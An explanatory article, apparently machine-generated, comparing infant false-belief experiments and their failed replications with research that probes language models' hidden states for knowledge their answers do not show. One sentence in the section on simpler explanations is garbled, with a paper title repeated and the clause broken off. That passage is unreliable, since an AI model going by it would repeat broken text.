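# Infant false-belief research and the evidence for hidden knowledge in language models

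## False-belief tests, looking measures and probes of hidden states

In developmental psychology, a false-belief test checks whether a person, usually a young child, understands that someone else can believe something untrue. Children begin to pass the standard version, in which they answer a question, at about age four. From 2005 on, psychologists reported that much younger children, some just over a year old, show the same understanding in where they look and how they help. Many concluded that infants have this understanding years before they can express it in an answer. Attempts to repeat these findings have since had mixed results (Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues, 2020, *Actions do not speak louder than words*).

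Researchers who study large language models now make the same kind of inference. They train a small classifier on a model's internal numbers, find that it separates true statements from false ones where the model's own answers do not, and infer that the model contains knowledge that its answers don't reveal. The resemblance matters because researchers have tested the infant argument for twenty years, and parts of it have failed.

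### The change-of-location test

In the task that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the child listening to the story where Maxi will look for his chocolate. According to the original abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of the two stories they heard, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. When 4- to 6-year-olds went wrong, they had forgotten where the object was at first in only about a fifth of cases, so forgetting explains little of their difficulty.

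Maxi's belief has to be false for the test to work. If he had watched the move, a child could give the right answer by reporting where the chocolate was, without considering what Maxi believed. Because he doesn't see the move, a child who does this wrongly picks the drawer. To say "the cupboard", a child apparently has to keep track of both where the chocolate is and where Maxi thinks it is, and use Maxi's belief to predict what he will do.

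That reasoning has a gap, because the story offers only two places to choose from. Medical Xpress (2021) describes experiments by the psychologist William Fabricius that add a third box, which stays empty throughout. Young children then split evenly between the box where Maxi left the chocolate and the one that never held any. A child who thinks only "he didn't see, so he'll get it wrong" would do this, and would also pass the test with two boxes. If Fabricius is right, passing the usual test at four or five reflects less than a full understanding of belief.

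Whatever passing means, the age at which children start to pass is very stable. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies containing 591 separate conditions. At 30 months, the youngest age in the data, children gave the wrong answer more than 80% of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time. Up to about 41 months they did reliably worse than chance, and from 48 months reliably better. For questions about another person's belief, the fitted line is

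ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months,

where p is the proportion of correct answers and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of being correct. Each extra year multiplies those odds by 2.94, which takes a group from 50% correct at 44 months to about 75% at 56 months.

Three-year-olds score below chance because they tend to choose the object's real location. If they were simply confused, they would guess between the two places and score about 50%. Their answers are also consistent, since in studies that repeated the test with new characters and objects, children gave the same kind of answer 84% of the time on average.

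Children scored about the same whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say, and whether Maxi was a doll, a drawing or a living person. Scores rose with age everywhere but differed between countries. At an age when American children were 50% correct, Australian children were 69% correct and Japanese children 40%.

Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, later pooled 91 papers and datasets on a variant in which a crayon box turns out to hold something else, such as candles. The child says what another person will think is inside, or what the child thought before opening it. Sobel again found that children improved with age. Wellman and colleagues (2001) had found no reliable difference between the two questions, but Sobel found that 3-year-olds did better on the question about their own earlier belief, while older children did better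 on the one about the other person's.

### Competence and performance

The 2001 analysis was also an attempt to settle what a child's wrong answer means. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a child can represent, from performance, what the child does on a given test. Performance depends on competence but also on memory, attention, language and the ability to hold back a tempting reply. Defenders of "early competence" held that 3-year-olds already understand false belief but that the test's other demands keep them from showing it.

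Wellman and colleagues set out what such a claim has to show:

- An easier test should help younger children more than older ones, since the difficulty of the test is supposed to be what separates them.
- It should lift the younger children above chance. A rise from 20% to 50% shows only that something has stopped misleading them.
- It should work for children well below the usual passing age. Otherwise the easier test has changed the date of the transition and left the transition itself in place.

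Easier versions of the task raised scores. A group that would otherwise have scored 50% scored 66% if the story presented the move as a trick on Maxi, and 68% if the chocolate was gone altogether by the time of the question. But these changes helped children of all ages about equally. Even for a task that combined a trick, an absent object and an explicit statement or picture of Maxi's belief, a statistical model predicted above-chance answers only from 40 months of age.

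This is strong evidence against early competence, but nearly everything in the analysis came from explicit tasks, in which the participant answers a question. A defender of early competence could still reply that the question itself was the obstacle, and that simplifying the task would not help as long as it included one.

### Three implicit measures

Implicit tasks remove the question. The experimenter stages some events and infers what the child understands from looking or helping.

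Looking time was the first of these measures used to test false-belief understanding in infants, and it relies on infants looking longer at events they did not expect. In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) had a woman hide a toy watermelon slice in a green box while the infant watched. The toy then moved into a yellow box while the opening at the back of the stage was shut and she could not see. The woman returned, reached into one of the boxes and held still while observers timed how long the infant looked. Infants who saw her reach into the yellow box, where the toy really was, looked longer than infants who saw her reach into the green one. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants had expected her to act on her false belief. Each infant saw only one ending, so the evidence is a difference between groups and cannot show what any single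 infant expected.

A second measure, anticipatory looking, records where a child looks before the actor has done anything. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007), in *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds*, first taught 25-month-olds that when two windows light up and a chime sounds, a woman will reach through one window 1.75 seconds later for a ball in the box below it. In one version of the test, a puppet puts the ball in the left-hand box. A phone rings and the woman turns away. The puppet moves the ball to the right-hand box, then removes it and leaves with it. The woman turns back, the windows light up, and an eye tracker registers the child's first glance. Across two versions of the story, 17 of 20 children looked first at the window that matched her false belief. Unlike longer looking at a finished event, this glance indicates a particular place. Because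 the ball has gone, the child cannot pass the test by looking at the object.

*Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009) tested infants by how they helped an adult, which requires more of them than looking. A man puts a toy caterpillar in one of two boxes and leaves the room. A second experimenter moves it to the other box and locks both. The man comes back, tugs at the box he used, now empty, and sits down looking puzzled. Of 25 infants aged 18 months, 18 went to the other box, where the caterpillar was. Another 25 saw the man watch the move before he tugged at the same empty box, and 21 of them went to the box he was tugging at. The man visibly struggled in the same way in both conditions, but in the second he knew the toy had been moved. The experimenters encouraged hesitant infants to help, but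 nobody asked them what the man believed.

### From hidden states to an answer

Instead of tracking gaze, researchers studying a language model can read every number it computes. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. To choose the next token, the model compares the final hidden state with a stored list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The sum is that token's score, or logit. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, and the program picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

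Now suppose that only YES and NO are allowed. The whole final hidden state h then affects the answer through one number, the logit margin:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = u · h,

where u is the difference between the stored lists for the two tokens, and the dot stands for the same multiplying and adding. The margin is also the logarithm of the odds of YES against NO, the same kind of quantity that Wellman and colleagues plotted against children's age. If m is above zero, the likelier answer is YES, and if it is below zero, NO.

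Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) infer from this, in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, that a hidden state can contain the right verdict while the answer gives no information about it. This can happen because the verdict lies in a combination of numbers that u does not pick up, or because the margin is higher for true cases than for false ones but has the same sign in every case. In their main example, a small model judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered YES every time.

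A probe is a way of looking for the missing verdict. The researcher runs the model on many items whose correct labels are known and saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. A linear probe then computes a score for each item,

s = w · h + b,

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until valid conclusions tend to score high and invalid ones low. The language model itself does not change.

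A probe must be tested on items that were not used to train it. A hidden state commonly holds a thousand numbers or more, so a probe can find a combination that fits its training examples by chance. Villuri and colleagues applied a stricter test to problems with 30 logical structures, each written out for 20 topics. They trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this until every structure had served as the test, so that the probe could not succeed by relying on argument patterns from its training data.

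Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve" and often written AUC. It is the chance that a measure scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An invented example with five conclusions shows how it works:

| Conclusion | Valid? | Logit margin | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 4.1 | YES |
| B | no | 2.9 | YES |
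| C | yes | 2.4 | YES |
| D | no | 1.6 | YES |
| E | no | 0.7 | YES |

Pairing each valid conclusion (A and C) with each invalid one (B, D and E) gives six pairs. A scores above all three invalid conclusions, while C scores above D and E but below B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC of the margin is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC of the answers is 0.5, the same as guessing, because all five answers are YES, which makes every pair a tie, and a tie counts as half.

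The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every margin would leave it at 0.83 but could completely change the model's answers. In the table, the model gets two out of five right, but it would get four right if it answered YES only when the margin was above 2. In the real experiment, the AUROC was 0.5 for the answers, 0.89 for the margin and 0.96 for the probe.

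In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge by the same kind of counting. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", they pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and count how often a score ranks the correct one higher. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may use hidden states, typically through a probe. On this definition, the model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the pairs correctly more often than any external score does, by more than chance variation would explain. The definition is precise and easy to test, but "knowledge" here means only the ability to support a correct ranking.

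### The inference that both fields share

The argument has the same form for infants and models. An indirect signal, such as a longer look or a high AUROC, is present, but the overt answer is wrong or absent. The conclusion is that the ability is there and something blocks its expression.

Researchers in both fields have proposed what might keep knowledge from showing in answers. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010), in *False-belief understanding in infants*, argue that a child who answers the question about Maxi must represent his belief, select that representation in response to the question, and suppress the urge to answer from the child's own knowledge. Looking requires only the first of these, and they suggest that doing all three at once overwhelms a young child. For the model that always said YES, Villuri and colleagues trace most of the failure to margins that all lie on the YES side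 of zero.

A mismatch between signal and answer does not by itself establish a hidden ability, because the answer may reflect the ability accurately and the signal may come from something else. Inferring a hidden ability from the mismatch takes five steps.

1. The signal is reproducible. Other laboratories should find the same looking or helping when they test new infants. Running a model again on identical inputs is a much weaker check, because the same computation will normally give the same numbers, so the signal also has to appear with new items, new wordings and other models.

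2. Nothing simpler produces it. An infant may look longer because a reach departs from the familiar arrangement of woman, toy and box. A probe may pick up the wording of the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for instance, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026)

A probe for whether a question fell before or after the end of the model's training data scored 98.2%, but features of the text alone reached 94.0 to 95.2%, because the year in the question nearly determines the label.

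3. The overt test was fair. If a clearer question or a better-placed cut-off brings out the right answer, the original test was at fault and the ability was within reach of ordinary behaviour all along. Southgate and colleagues suspect that young children hear "where" in the standard question as a request for the location of the object, which would produce the typical error even in a child who understood Maxi's belief.

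4. Other measures agree. If looking and helping both depend on an understanding of false belief, children who do well on one should tend to do well on the other, and on explicit tasks once they are old enough. A probe's verdicts should likewise fit with other evidence of what the model has computed, such as its logit margins or its answers to a different prompt.

5. What was detected deserves the name "belief" or "knowledge". Southgate and colleagues concede that a child could pass their test with the rule that people search where they last saw a thing, without attributing any belief to the woman. A successful probe shows that an outside observer can work out the truth from a hidden state, and it remains a further question whether the model itself makes any use of that information.

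## The argument that infants understand false belief before they can say so

Psychologists knew before the infant studies that where children look can differ from what they say. In 1994 Wendy Clements and Josef Perner showed children a toy mouse that leaves its cheese in one place. Somebody moves the cheese while the mouse isn't looking, and the experimenter says the mouse is coming back and wonders aloud where he will look. According to Buttelmann and colleagues' summary, children from about two years and eleven months looked towards where the mouse had left the cheese, and younger children did not. Yet when an experimenter directly asks children of that age where the mouse will look, they name the cheese's real location. *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl*, a later study of the explicit task, counts seven studies that looked for this early correct gaze in children just short of three, and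 all seven found it.

On that evidence, children look in the right place about a year before they give the right answer. Later studies estimated the gap at nearly three years, and then at more than three.

### The founding experiments

Onishi and Baillargeon tested 56 infants with the toy watermelon slice, in four conditions. In one, the woman missed the toy's move from the green box to the yellow. In another, she watched that move. In a third, she watched the yellow box slide towards the green one and back while the toy stayed in the green box. In the last, she saw the toy go into the yellow box but missed its return to the green. In each condition, seven infants then saw her reach into the green box and seven saw her reach into the yellow. In all four conditions, infants looked longer when she reached into the box where she had no reason to expect the toy.

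The four conditions rule out several simple expectations. An infant who expected the woman to reach for the toy's real location would have predicted the wrong box in both false-belief conditions. One who expected her to reach where she had reached before, which was always the green box, would have been wrong whenever she believed the toy was in the yellow one. One who expected her to reach for whatever she had last paid attention to would have been wrong when the yellow box slid out and back.

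The infants' responses could still be explained by an expectation that people look for a thing where they last saw it. Onishi and Baillargeon preferred to credit the infants with an understanding of belief, for two reasons. First, they assumed that children are born with a system for interpreting behaviour in terms of mental states, which is more or less the point in dispute. Second, they cited results in which infants predicted where someone would search when she had not seen the toy disappear and had to work out its location from clues. That would be much better evidence, but in 2005 they could cite only two conference presentations for it.

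Southgate and colleagues noted that the infants' surprise could have another explanation, because young children tend to expect an ignorant person to get things wrong. An infant with that expectation would be surprised to see the woman go straight to the toy, even if the infant had no idea where she thought it was. In their own experiment, Southgate's team therefore removed the ball from the scene. Both boxes were then empty, so either window would be wrong, and an infant who only expected a mistake would have no reason to expect the actor to choose one window over the other.

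They also needed two versions of the story. In version A, the woman watches the puppet put the ball in the left-hand box, move it to the right-hand box, and go back to close the left-hand lid. She then turns away, and the puppet takes the ball from the right-hand box and leaves. In version B, the one described earlier, she turns away while the ball is still in the left-hand box, so she misses both its move to the right-hand box and its removal. The table shows which window a child would look at under different rules.

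| What the child goes by | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the woman thinks the ball is | right | left |
| The first box the ball was in | left | left |
| The last box the ball was in | right | right |
| The last box the puppet handled | right | right |
| The last box the woman attended to | left | left |
| The window that opened last in training | right | right |

Children using any of the shortcuts would look to the same side in both versions, while children following the woman's belief would switch sides. If the children used some mixture of the shortcuts and a proportion q looked right in version A, the same proportion should look right in version B, where the correct side is left. Their average score would then be (q + (1 − q)) / 2, or 50%, whatever the mixture. Instead, nine of ten children looked right in version A and only two of ten in version B. The design rules out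 these shortcuts, but it can't separate belief from the rule about where the woman last saw the ball.

The study's weak point is its controls. Southgate and colleagues left out a true-belief condition. They reasoned that such a condition has no clear prediction when the ball is gone, and that when the ball is present a child might look at it simply because it is there. The only positive control, a check that the method can detect anticipation, was the second training film, in which a child had to look at the correct window before it opened. Eleven of the 36 children did not, and they were excluded from the analysis, along with five others. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) found no sign of anticipation in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. They also report that the original delay between the signal and the opening of the window was 2.75 seconds,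 not the 1.75 seconds stated in the original article.

Critics of looking measures had objected that an infant who looks longer may only have noticed something unusual. Buttelmann and colleagues designed the helping task to meet that objection and tried it on three age groups. Among 24 children aged two and a half, ten of twelve fetched the toy for the man who didn't know it had moved, and nine of twelve opened the empty box for the man who did. The 18-month-olds, as already reported, did much the same. At 16 months, 20 of 25 infants went to the toy when the man was mistaken, but so did 11 of 25 when he wasn't. The difference is reliable, but the second figure is close to an even split, which may mean that some of the younger infants just wanted the toy. Another eighteen 18-month-olds and twenty-six 16-month-olds never helped, so they provided no data.

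Buttelmann and colleagues argue that the infants' way of helping can't be explained by their seeing only that the man doesn't know where the toy is. An infant who saw only that would have no reason to stop helping him with the box he is tugging at. To see that he wants the toy, the infant has to suppose that he thinks it is inside. The researchers leave open whether this understanding is the same kind as a five-year-old's.

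The youngest participants were seven months old. *The Social Sense* (Kovács, Téglás and Endress, 2010) used animated films in which a character puts a ball on a table and the ball rolls behind a screen. The ball then stays or leaves, and the character may or may not be there to see. At the end the screen drops. Adults only had to press a button when they saw the ball, so the character's belief was irrelevant to their task. But the 24 adults in the first experiment responded faster when only the character had reason to expect the ball than when neither of them did.

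The experiment measured infants' looking time, and the ball was always missing at the end. A group of 14 infants looked longer at the empty space when the character had left before the ball did, and so would still expect the ball to be there. Another 14 saw the same films without the screen dropping and showed no difference in looking time, so the earlier events alone did not produce the effect. A further group showed the effect even when a pile of boxes appeared at the end instead of the character.

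Kovács and colleagues concluded that people register others' beliefs automatically from the first year of life, and that these beliefs affect behaviour much as their own do. This is a little hard to reconcile with the other studies. A child who passes the Maxi test keeps Maxi's belief separate from their own. The seven-month-olds looked longer at an outcome that they themselves had good reason to expect. This shows that what the character saw influenced them, but not that they kept track of whose expectation it was.

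### From infant looking to early competence

The psychologists Renée Baillargeon, Rose Scott and Alan Leslie and the philosopher Peter Carruthers have used results like these to defend versions of the argument that infants already represent false beliefs and that three-year-olds fail the explicit task for other reasons.

The argument starts from the premise that infants respond, in many kinds of situations, to what another person has reason to believe. *Psychological Reasoning in Infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016) reviews the evidence. For instance, infants adjusted their expectations when someone told a woman "The ball is in the cup!", but not when she heard only "I like the cup!".

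The next premise is that an understanding of belief explains all these results more simply than a separate rule for each case would. An experiment with two toy penguins, one solid and one that came in two pieces, provides some support for this. Eighteen-month-olds repeatedly saw a woman hide a key in the two-piece penguin. While she was away, an experimenter put the pieces together, which made the penguins look alike, then placed the two-piece penguin under a transparent cover and the solid one under an opaque cover. The woman came back with her key. Since the two-piece penguin had always been in pieces when she arrived, she should mistake the penguin she could see for the solid one and reach for the opaque cover. Infants looked longer when she reached for the transparent cover, and the pattern reversed if she had watched the experimenter. A rule about where she last saw the penguin can't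 explain the first result, because she had seen neither penguin go under its cover.

To explain why older children fail the test, the argument adds a third premise, that answering a question takes abilities that have nothing to do with belief. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?* (Wang and Leslie, 2016) develops Leslie's account, in which the mind produces several candidate beliefs to attribute to Maxi. A selection process then picks the child's own belief by default, and it can pick a different one only if it is strong enough to inhibit that choice. The default is often sensible because most ordinary beliefs are true, but it gives the wrong answer when Maxi's belief is false, as it is in the test.

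Some independent evidence supports a role for inhibition. Children aged three to six who are better at saying "day" to a picture of the moon and "night" to a picture of the sun also tend to do better on explicit false-belief tasks. But Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016) point out in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task* that this correlation would arise whether inhibition helps children to acquire the concept of false belief or only to express it.

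Another possible explanation is pragmatics, or working out what a speaker means by a question. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, proposes that children's experience of talk about beliefs changes how they interpret the test, and that this accounts for the shift at about four. Small changes in wording can matter. Children aged three and a half answer above chance when asked where Sally, who plays Maxi's part in a common version of the story, will look *first* for her marble.

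Baillargeon and Scott's group had two-and-a-half-year-olds watch an experimenter ask another adult where Sally would look. Baillargeon and colleagues report that the children looked longer when the adult gave the wrong answer, so they apparently followed both the story and the question. General difficulty with language therefore doesn't explain why children this age fail when asked the question themselves. On this view, the trouble starts when they have to produce the answer.

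Perner and the psychologist Ted Ruffman objected that if three-year-olds fail because they are drawn to the object's real location, 15-month-olds should fail too, since they presumably have less self-control. Southgate and colleagues reply that the verbal question may itself draw children to the real location. That answer is coherent, but it relies heavily on the effect of the question, and Wang and Leslie have reported signs of the same default in anticipatory gaze, which requires no answer from the child.

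### Explicit tasks with fewer demands

If the demands of answering hide an ability, removing enough of them should reveal it. Wellman and colleagues had found that easier tasks did not lift the youngest children above chance. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon, who defend early competence, argued that earlier experimenters had not reduced the demands of answering enough. Taking the object out of the story weakens the pull of its real location, but children still have to understand the question and form a reply.

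In their story, Emma finds an apple in one of two containers, moves it to the other and goes out to play. Her brother takes the apple to an undisclosed place, and Emma comes back to look for it. During the story, the experimenter twice showed the child a pair of pictures and asked an easy question, such as "Where is Emma's ball?", so the child could practise answering by pointing. At the end, 25 of 32 children aged about two and a half pointed to the container where Emma would expect to find her apple.

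A second group of 32 had practice questions with only one picture to point at, and 19 of them passed, which is not reliably above chance. The older half of this group, at 33 months, still did well (13 of 16), but only 6 of the 16 younger children, at 30 months, passed. Children also failed with fewer practice questions, or when the apple stayed in the scene. Setoh and colleagues had predicted the second failure, because practice in answering should not help a child resist a strong pull towards a visible or known location. Baillargeon told the University of Illinois News Bureau that with practice "you won't be taken so much by surprise with the question."

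Scott, Roby and Setoh, in *2.5-year-olds succeed in identity and location elicited-response false-belief tasks*, repeated the experiment with 96 children and added a story in which a girl fails to recognise her ball after it has unfolded into a toy rabbit. They added this story because some psychologists think young children track only where a person last encountered an object, which would not be enough to understand a mistake about what the object is. Children passed both stories when the practice and test questions all used "where" or all used "which", but scored at chance when the question words differed.

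These results meet the standard that Wellman and colleagues set, above-chance answers well below the usual age, and they are the strongest support for early competence from children's own answers. But Emma believes the apple is in the last place it was before it left the story, so a child could pass by pointing there without considering Emma at all. The same shortcut works for the ball that becomes a rabbit. Southgate and colleagues had used two versions of their film to rule out this shortcut.

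Researchers also disagreed about whether the explanation fits results from other tasks. Rubio-Fernández, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2017), in *Can processing demands explain toddlers' performance in false-belief tasks?*, argued that other tasks requiring little inhibition count against it. Scott, Setoh and Baillargeon (2017), in *Reply to Rubio-Fernández et al*, replied that traditional tasks differ in the demands they place on toddlers. Results from other groups are mixed. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, tested 230 children aged three to six and found that the younger children were as likely to pass as the older ones when they didn't have to set aside their own knowledge. However, *Mistaken Max befriends Duplo girl* found that acting out the story was no easier for children than the standard task.

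### Why the case persuaded, and what it risked

By the middle of the 2010s, the case looked strong mainly because the evidence was so varied. Laboratories in Illinois, London, Leipzig and Budapest, among others, had reported positive results from looking time, anticipatory looking, helping and pointing. Baillargeon and colleagues could also cite recordings of brain activity at six months and positive results from 22- to 40-month-olds in rural communities in China, Ecuador and Fiji. The methods also had different weaknesses. A preference for novelty might make an infant look longer but wouldn't lead the infant to unlock a particular box, and the attraction of a toy can't explain a glance at an empty box. An understanding of belief would explain all of these results.

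The argument had a precedent in research on hidden objects. Young infants fail to search for them, which psychologists once took to mean that infants don't know the objects still exist. Looking-time studies suggested otherwise, and Setoh and colleagues note that the field came to accept that infants can represent a hidden object and can plan a reach, but can't yet do both at once.

The agreement between studies is weaker evidence if many unsuccessful studies went unpublished, and we cannot learn how many did from a review of published findings. The experiments were also small, with seven infants in each of Onishi and Baillargeon's groups and ten in each of Southgate and colleagues' versions, so one or two children behaving differently could have changed the results.

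Still, the early-competence account made predictions that could have failed. Two-and-a-half-year-olds might have stayed at chance however easy the question became. The account also predicts that a looking task gets harder as processing load increases, and *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* reported that it does. But the account has no measure of load independent of whether children pass. When 30-month-olds failed with one-picture practice and 33-month-olds succeeded, Setoh and colleagues concluded that the younger children needed practice more like the test, and almost any pattern of ages could have been explained in a similar way. Failure on an implicit task can likewise be attributed to processing load.

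The prediction most open to refutation was that new infants of the same age would look and help in the same way if another laboratory repeated the original procedure. This prediction did not depend on processing load.

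## Whether the infant findings replicate

Southgate and colleagues' count of 17 correct first looks out of 20 is unlikely to be luck. Children looking at random would produce a split that lopsided about three times in a thousand.

But twenty children are too few to show how common the correct look is. The exact 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the count, runs from 62% to 97%, so the share of toddlers who look at the wrong window could be anywhere from almost none to more than a third. In version B of the film, where a child who just looks at the ball's last location would look at the wrong window, eight of ten children looked at the correct one. The interval for that result is 44% to 97%, which includes the rate expected from guessing.

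### Repeats with two-year-olds

Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018, *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*) filmed their own close copy of version B. In their first experiment they showed it to 48 children, most aged two or three. Only 20 met the original criteria for inclusion, and 7 of those looked first at the correct door. This experiment also contained two new conditions, and the delay between the chime and the opening of the door varied, so the team ran a second experiment only to repeat the original. They preregistered it, meaning they publicly recorded their design and analysis plan before collecting the data.

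The researchers wanted usable data from 50 children aged 25 months. After testing 78, they had usable data from 17, mainly because 51 had failed to look at the correct door in the second training film. At that rate they would have had to test about 230 children to reach 50, and they stopped. Of the 17, 6 looked first at the correct door, and on average the group looked at the wrong door for nearly three times as long as the correct one. When the researchers added back the children who had failed the training film, 28 of 58 looked first at the correct door.

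Adults did better with the same films. Of the 54 who met the criteria, 36 looked first at the correct door, which is significantly more than half. But the team had to test 115 adults to get those 54. With those who had failed the training film included, 46 of 75 looked first at the correct door, which falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). The copied films were also flawed, because the chime lasted two seconds instead of one and the door therefore opened a second later than in the original. Schuwerk and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because other laboratories that used the original films also lost many children and found no effect.

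Wang and Leslie had earlier reported success with the original material, with 19 of 27 children and 28 of 44 adults looking first at the correct window. Both figures are significantly above chance only in a one-tailed test, which ignores the possibility of an effect in the opposite direction. Wang and Leslie also used different rules for excluding participants.

Kampis and colleagues, including two of the three original authors, Southgate and Csibra, used the original films and stayed close to the original criteria. They tested 80 toddlers in Copenhagen and 80 in Budapest. After exclusions, 49 remained, and 22 of them (45%) looked first at the correct side. The exact interval was 31% to 60%, which doesn't overlap with the original one. They concluded that the original effect isn't reliable and that researchers should stop using it as evidence that two-year-olds attribute false beliefs.

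These toddlers tended to look longer at the right-hand window, which is correct in version A and wrong in version B. A follow-up analysis suggested that many were looking to the same side as in the training film they had just seen. Kaltefleiter and colleagues found a similar split in 2022 with a different film, in which a cat follows a mouse through a forked tunnel. They tested the same 185 children at two, three and four years old. The children did no better than chance overall at any age, because they did well in one false-belief condition and badly in the other. A child who looks wherever the object was last would show the same split, and this is one of several object-tracking explanations for such results.

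### Four tasks with adults

Researchers who think infants track beliefs usually also think the same ability keeps working automatically in adults. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?* (Kulke, 2018) tested 119 adults on the original films from four anticipatory-looking tasks. One was the two-window task that Senju and colleagues had used successfully with adults in 2009. The others came from Schneider and colleagues, from Low and Watts, and from Surian and Geraci, whose films have an animated triangle as the main character. This study was also preregistered, and Schneider co-authored it.

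| Task | Where the adults looked in the false-belief films | Original result repeated? |
|---|---|---|
| Southgate and colleagues | At the believed location in version A, at the other side in version B | No |
| Surian and Geraci | First at the believed location 33 times, first at the real location 50 times | No |
| Schneider and colleagues | Longer at the real location, though less so than when the belief was true | In part |
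| Low and Watts | Mostly at the believed location | Yes |

A second group of 82 adults saw only the Schneider films and gave the same result, so fatigue from doing four tasks doesn't explain the failure to replicate. Exclusions were again high, with only 43 of the 119 adults in the first group meeting the criteria for all four tasks. Scores on one task did not reliably predict scores on another.

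Kulke then examined the one task that had replicated. In both of its training films, the object went to the side that would later be correct. The actress also turned towards that side just before the measurement began. Either cue could draw viewers' eyes there without their thinking about what she believed.

To check, the researchers made new versions of the films. They scored each adult as the time spent looking at the correct side minus the time spent looking at the incorrect side, divided by the total, so that zero is chance. The average was 0.29 with the original films, 0.20 when the object went to a different side in each training film, and −0.08 when the actress also turned the other way. Only the first is reliably above zero. But the groups contained 20, 16 and 18 adults, and the differences between them were not reliable. The cues may well explain the original effect, but showing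 this would take a larger experiment.

### Looking time and helping

Anticipatory looking has had the most attention, partly because every laboratory can show the same film on a screen. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reports that 36 of the 65 published and unpublished studies in Kulke and Rakoczy's 2018 overview used this measure. Failed and partial replications outnumbered successful ones for every measure. The overview did not formally analyze effect sizes, so it shows that replication problems are widespread but not how large the true effects might be.

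A 2019 meta-analysis by Barone, Corradi and Gomila pooled 56 conditions with 1,469 infants. Pooling that many results makes the average more precise, but it can't recover unreported experiments or show whether the infants in a given experiment were following the action at all.

The evidence from helping tasks is mixed. Crivello and Poulin-Dubois reported in 2018 that they could not reproduce Buttelmann and colleagues' result. In the same year, Powell and colleagues repeated several implicit tasks and had more success with helping than with looking time. They suggested that children can solve the tasks that replicate by distinguishing someone who knows from someone who doesn't, while the tasks that fail require understanding what the other person wrongly believes.

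Some partial successes fit this suggestion. In several studies, children responded correctly when the other person's belief was true and at random when it was false, as expected if they could tell only whether a person knows something. But Buttelmann and colleagues had argued that this suggestion can't explain how the infants in their study helped.

### ManyBabies 2

ManyBabies is a consortium of laboratories that tests well-known findings about infants on large samples. Its second project, ManyBabies 2, brought together researchers from both sides of the false-belief dispute, including Baillargeon, Southgate, Perner and Poulin-Dubois. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. Zimmer, a co-author, reproduces the full manuscript. *Child Development* accepted the study plan before data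 collection began. The finished manuscript was under review there in 2025, and a university repository still listed it as a preprint in February 2026.

The group first tested whether viewers distinguish a character who knows where something is from one who doesn't. This distinction is simpler than false belief, and there is little point in testing for false belief with a method that can't detect whether viewers make it.

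They made new animated films in which a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of the two exits and hides in the box beside it. The bear follows and is out of sight inside the tunnel for four seconds. During that time, a viewer who expects it to come out on a particular side can look there before it appears. In all four training films, the bear finds the mouse.

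In the test films, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. In the knowledge version, the bear watches the mouse go to both boxes. The bear leaves briefly in between, but nothing moves while it is away. In the ignorance version, the bear stands outside a door at the rear, facing away, until the mouse has settled in the second box. In both versions, the bear then enters the tunnel and the picture freezes. A viewer who takes account of what the bear knows should look towards the mouse's side more in the knowledge version than in the ignorance version.

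The final sample contained 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The laboratories had tested 809 toddlers, so they lost about a third, a much smaller share than in the earlier repeats. The main comparison used only the first test film each person saw. The group's statistical models give these estimates of how often, and for how much of the time, viewers looked towards the exit on the mouse's side:

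| | Bear knows | Bear doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, first look | 62% | 40% |
| Adults, looking time | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers, first look | 57% | 69% |
| Toddlers, looking time | 56% | 66% |

Adults did what the group had predicted. When the bear was ignorant, they even tended to look at the wrong exit, as though they expected ignorance to lead to a mistake. The toddlers showed the opposite of the predicted difference. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two statistical models account for the same data. For adults, a model in which the bear's knowledge mattered did over a thousand times better than one in which it didn't. For toddlers, it did about 21 times better on looking time, which is strong evidence for the reversed difference, but only 2.4 times better on first looks, which is weak evidence.

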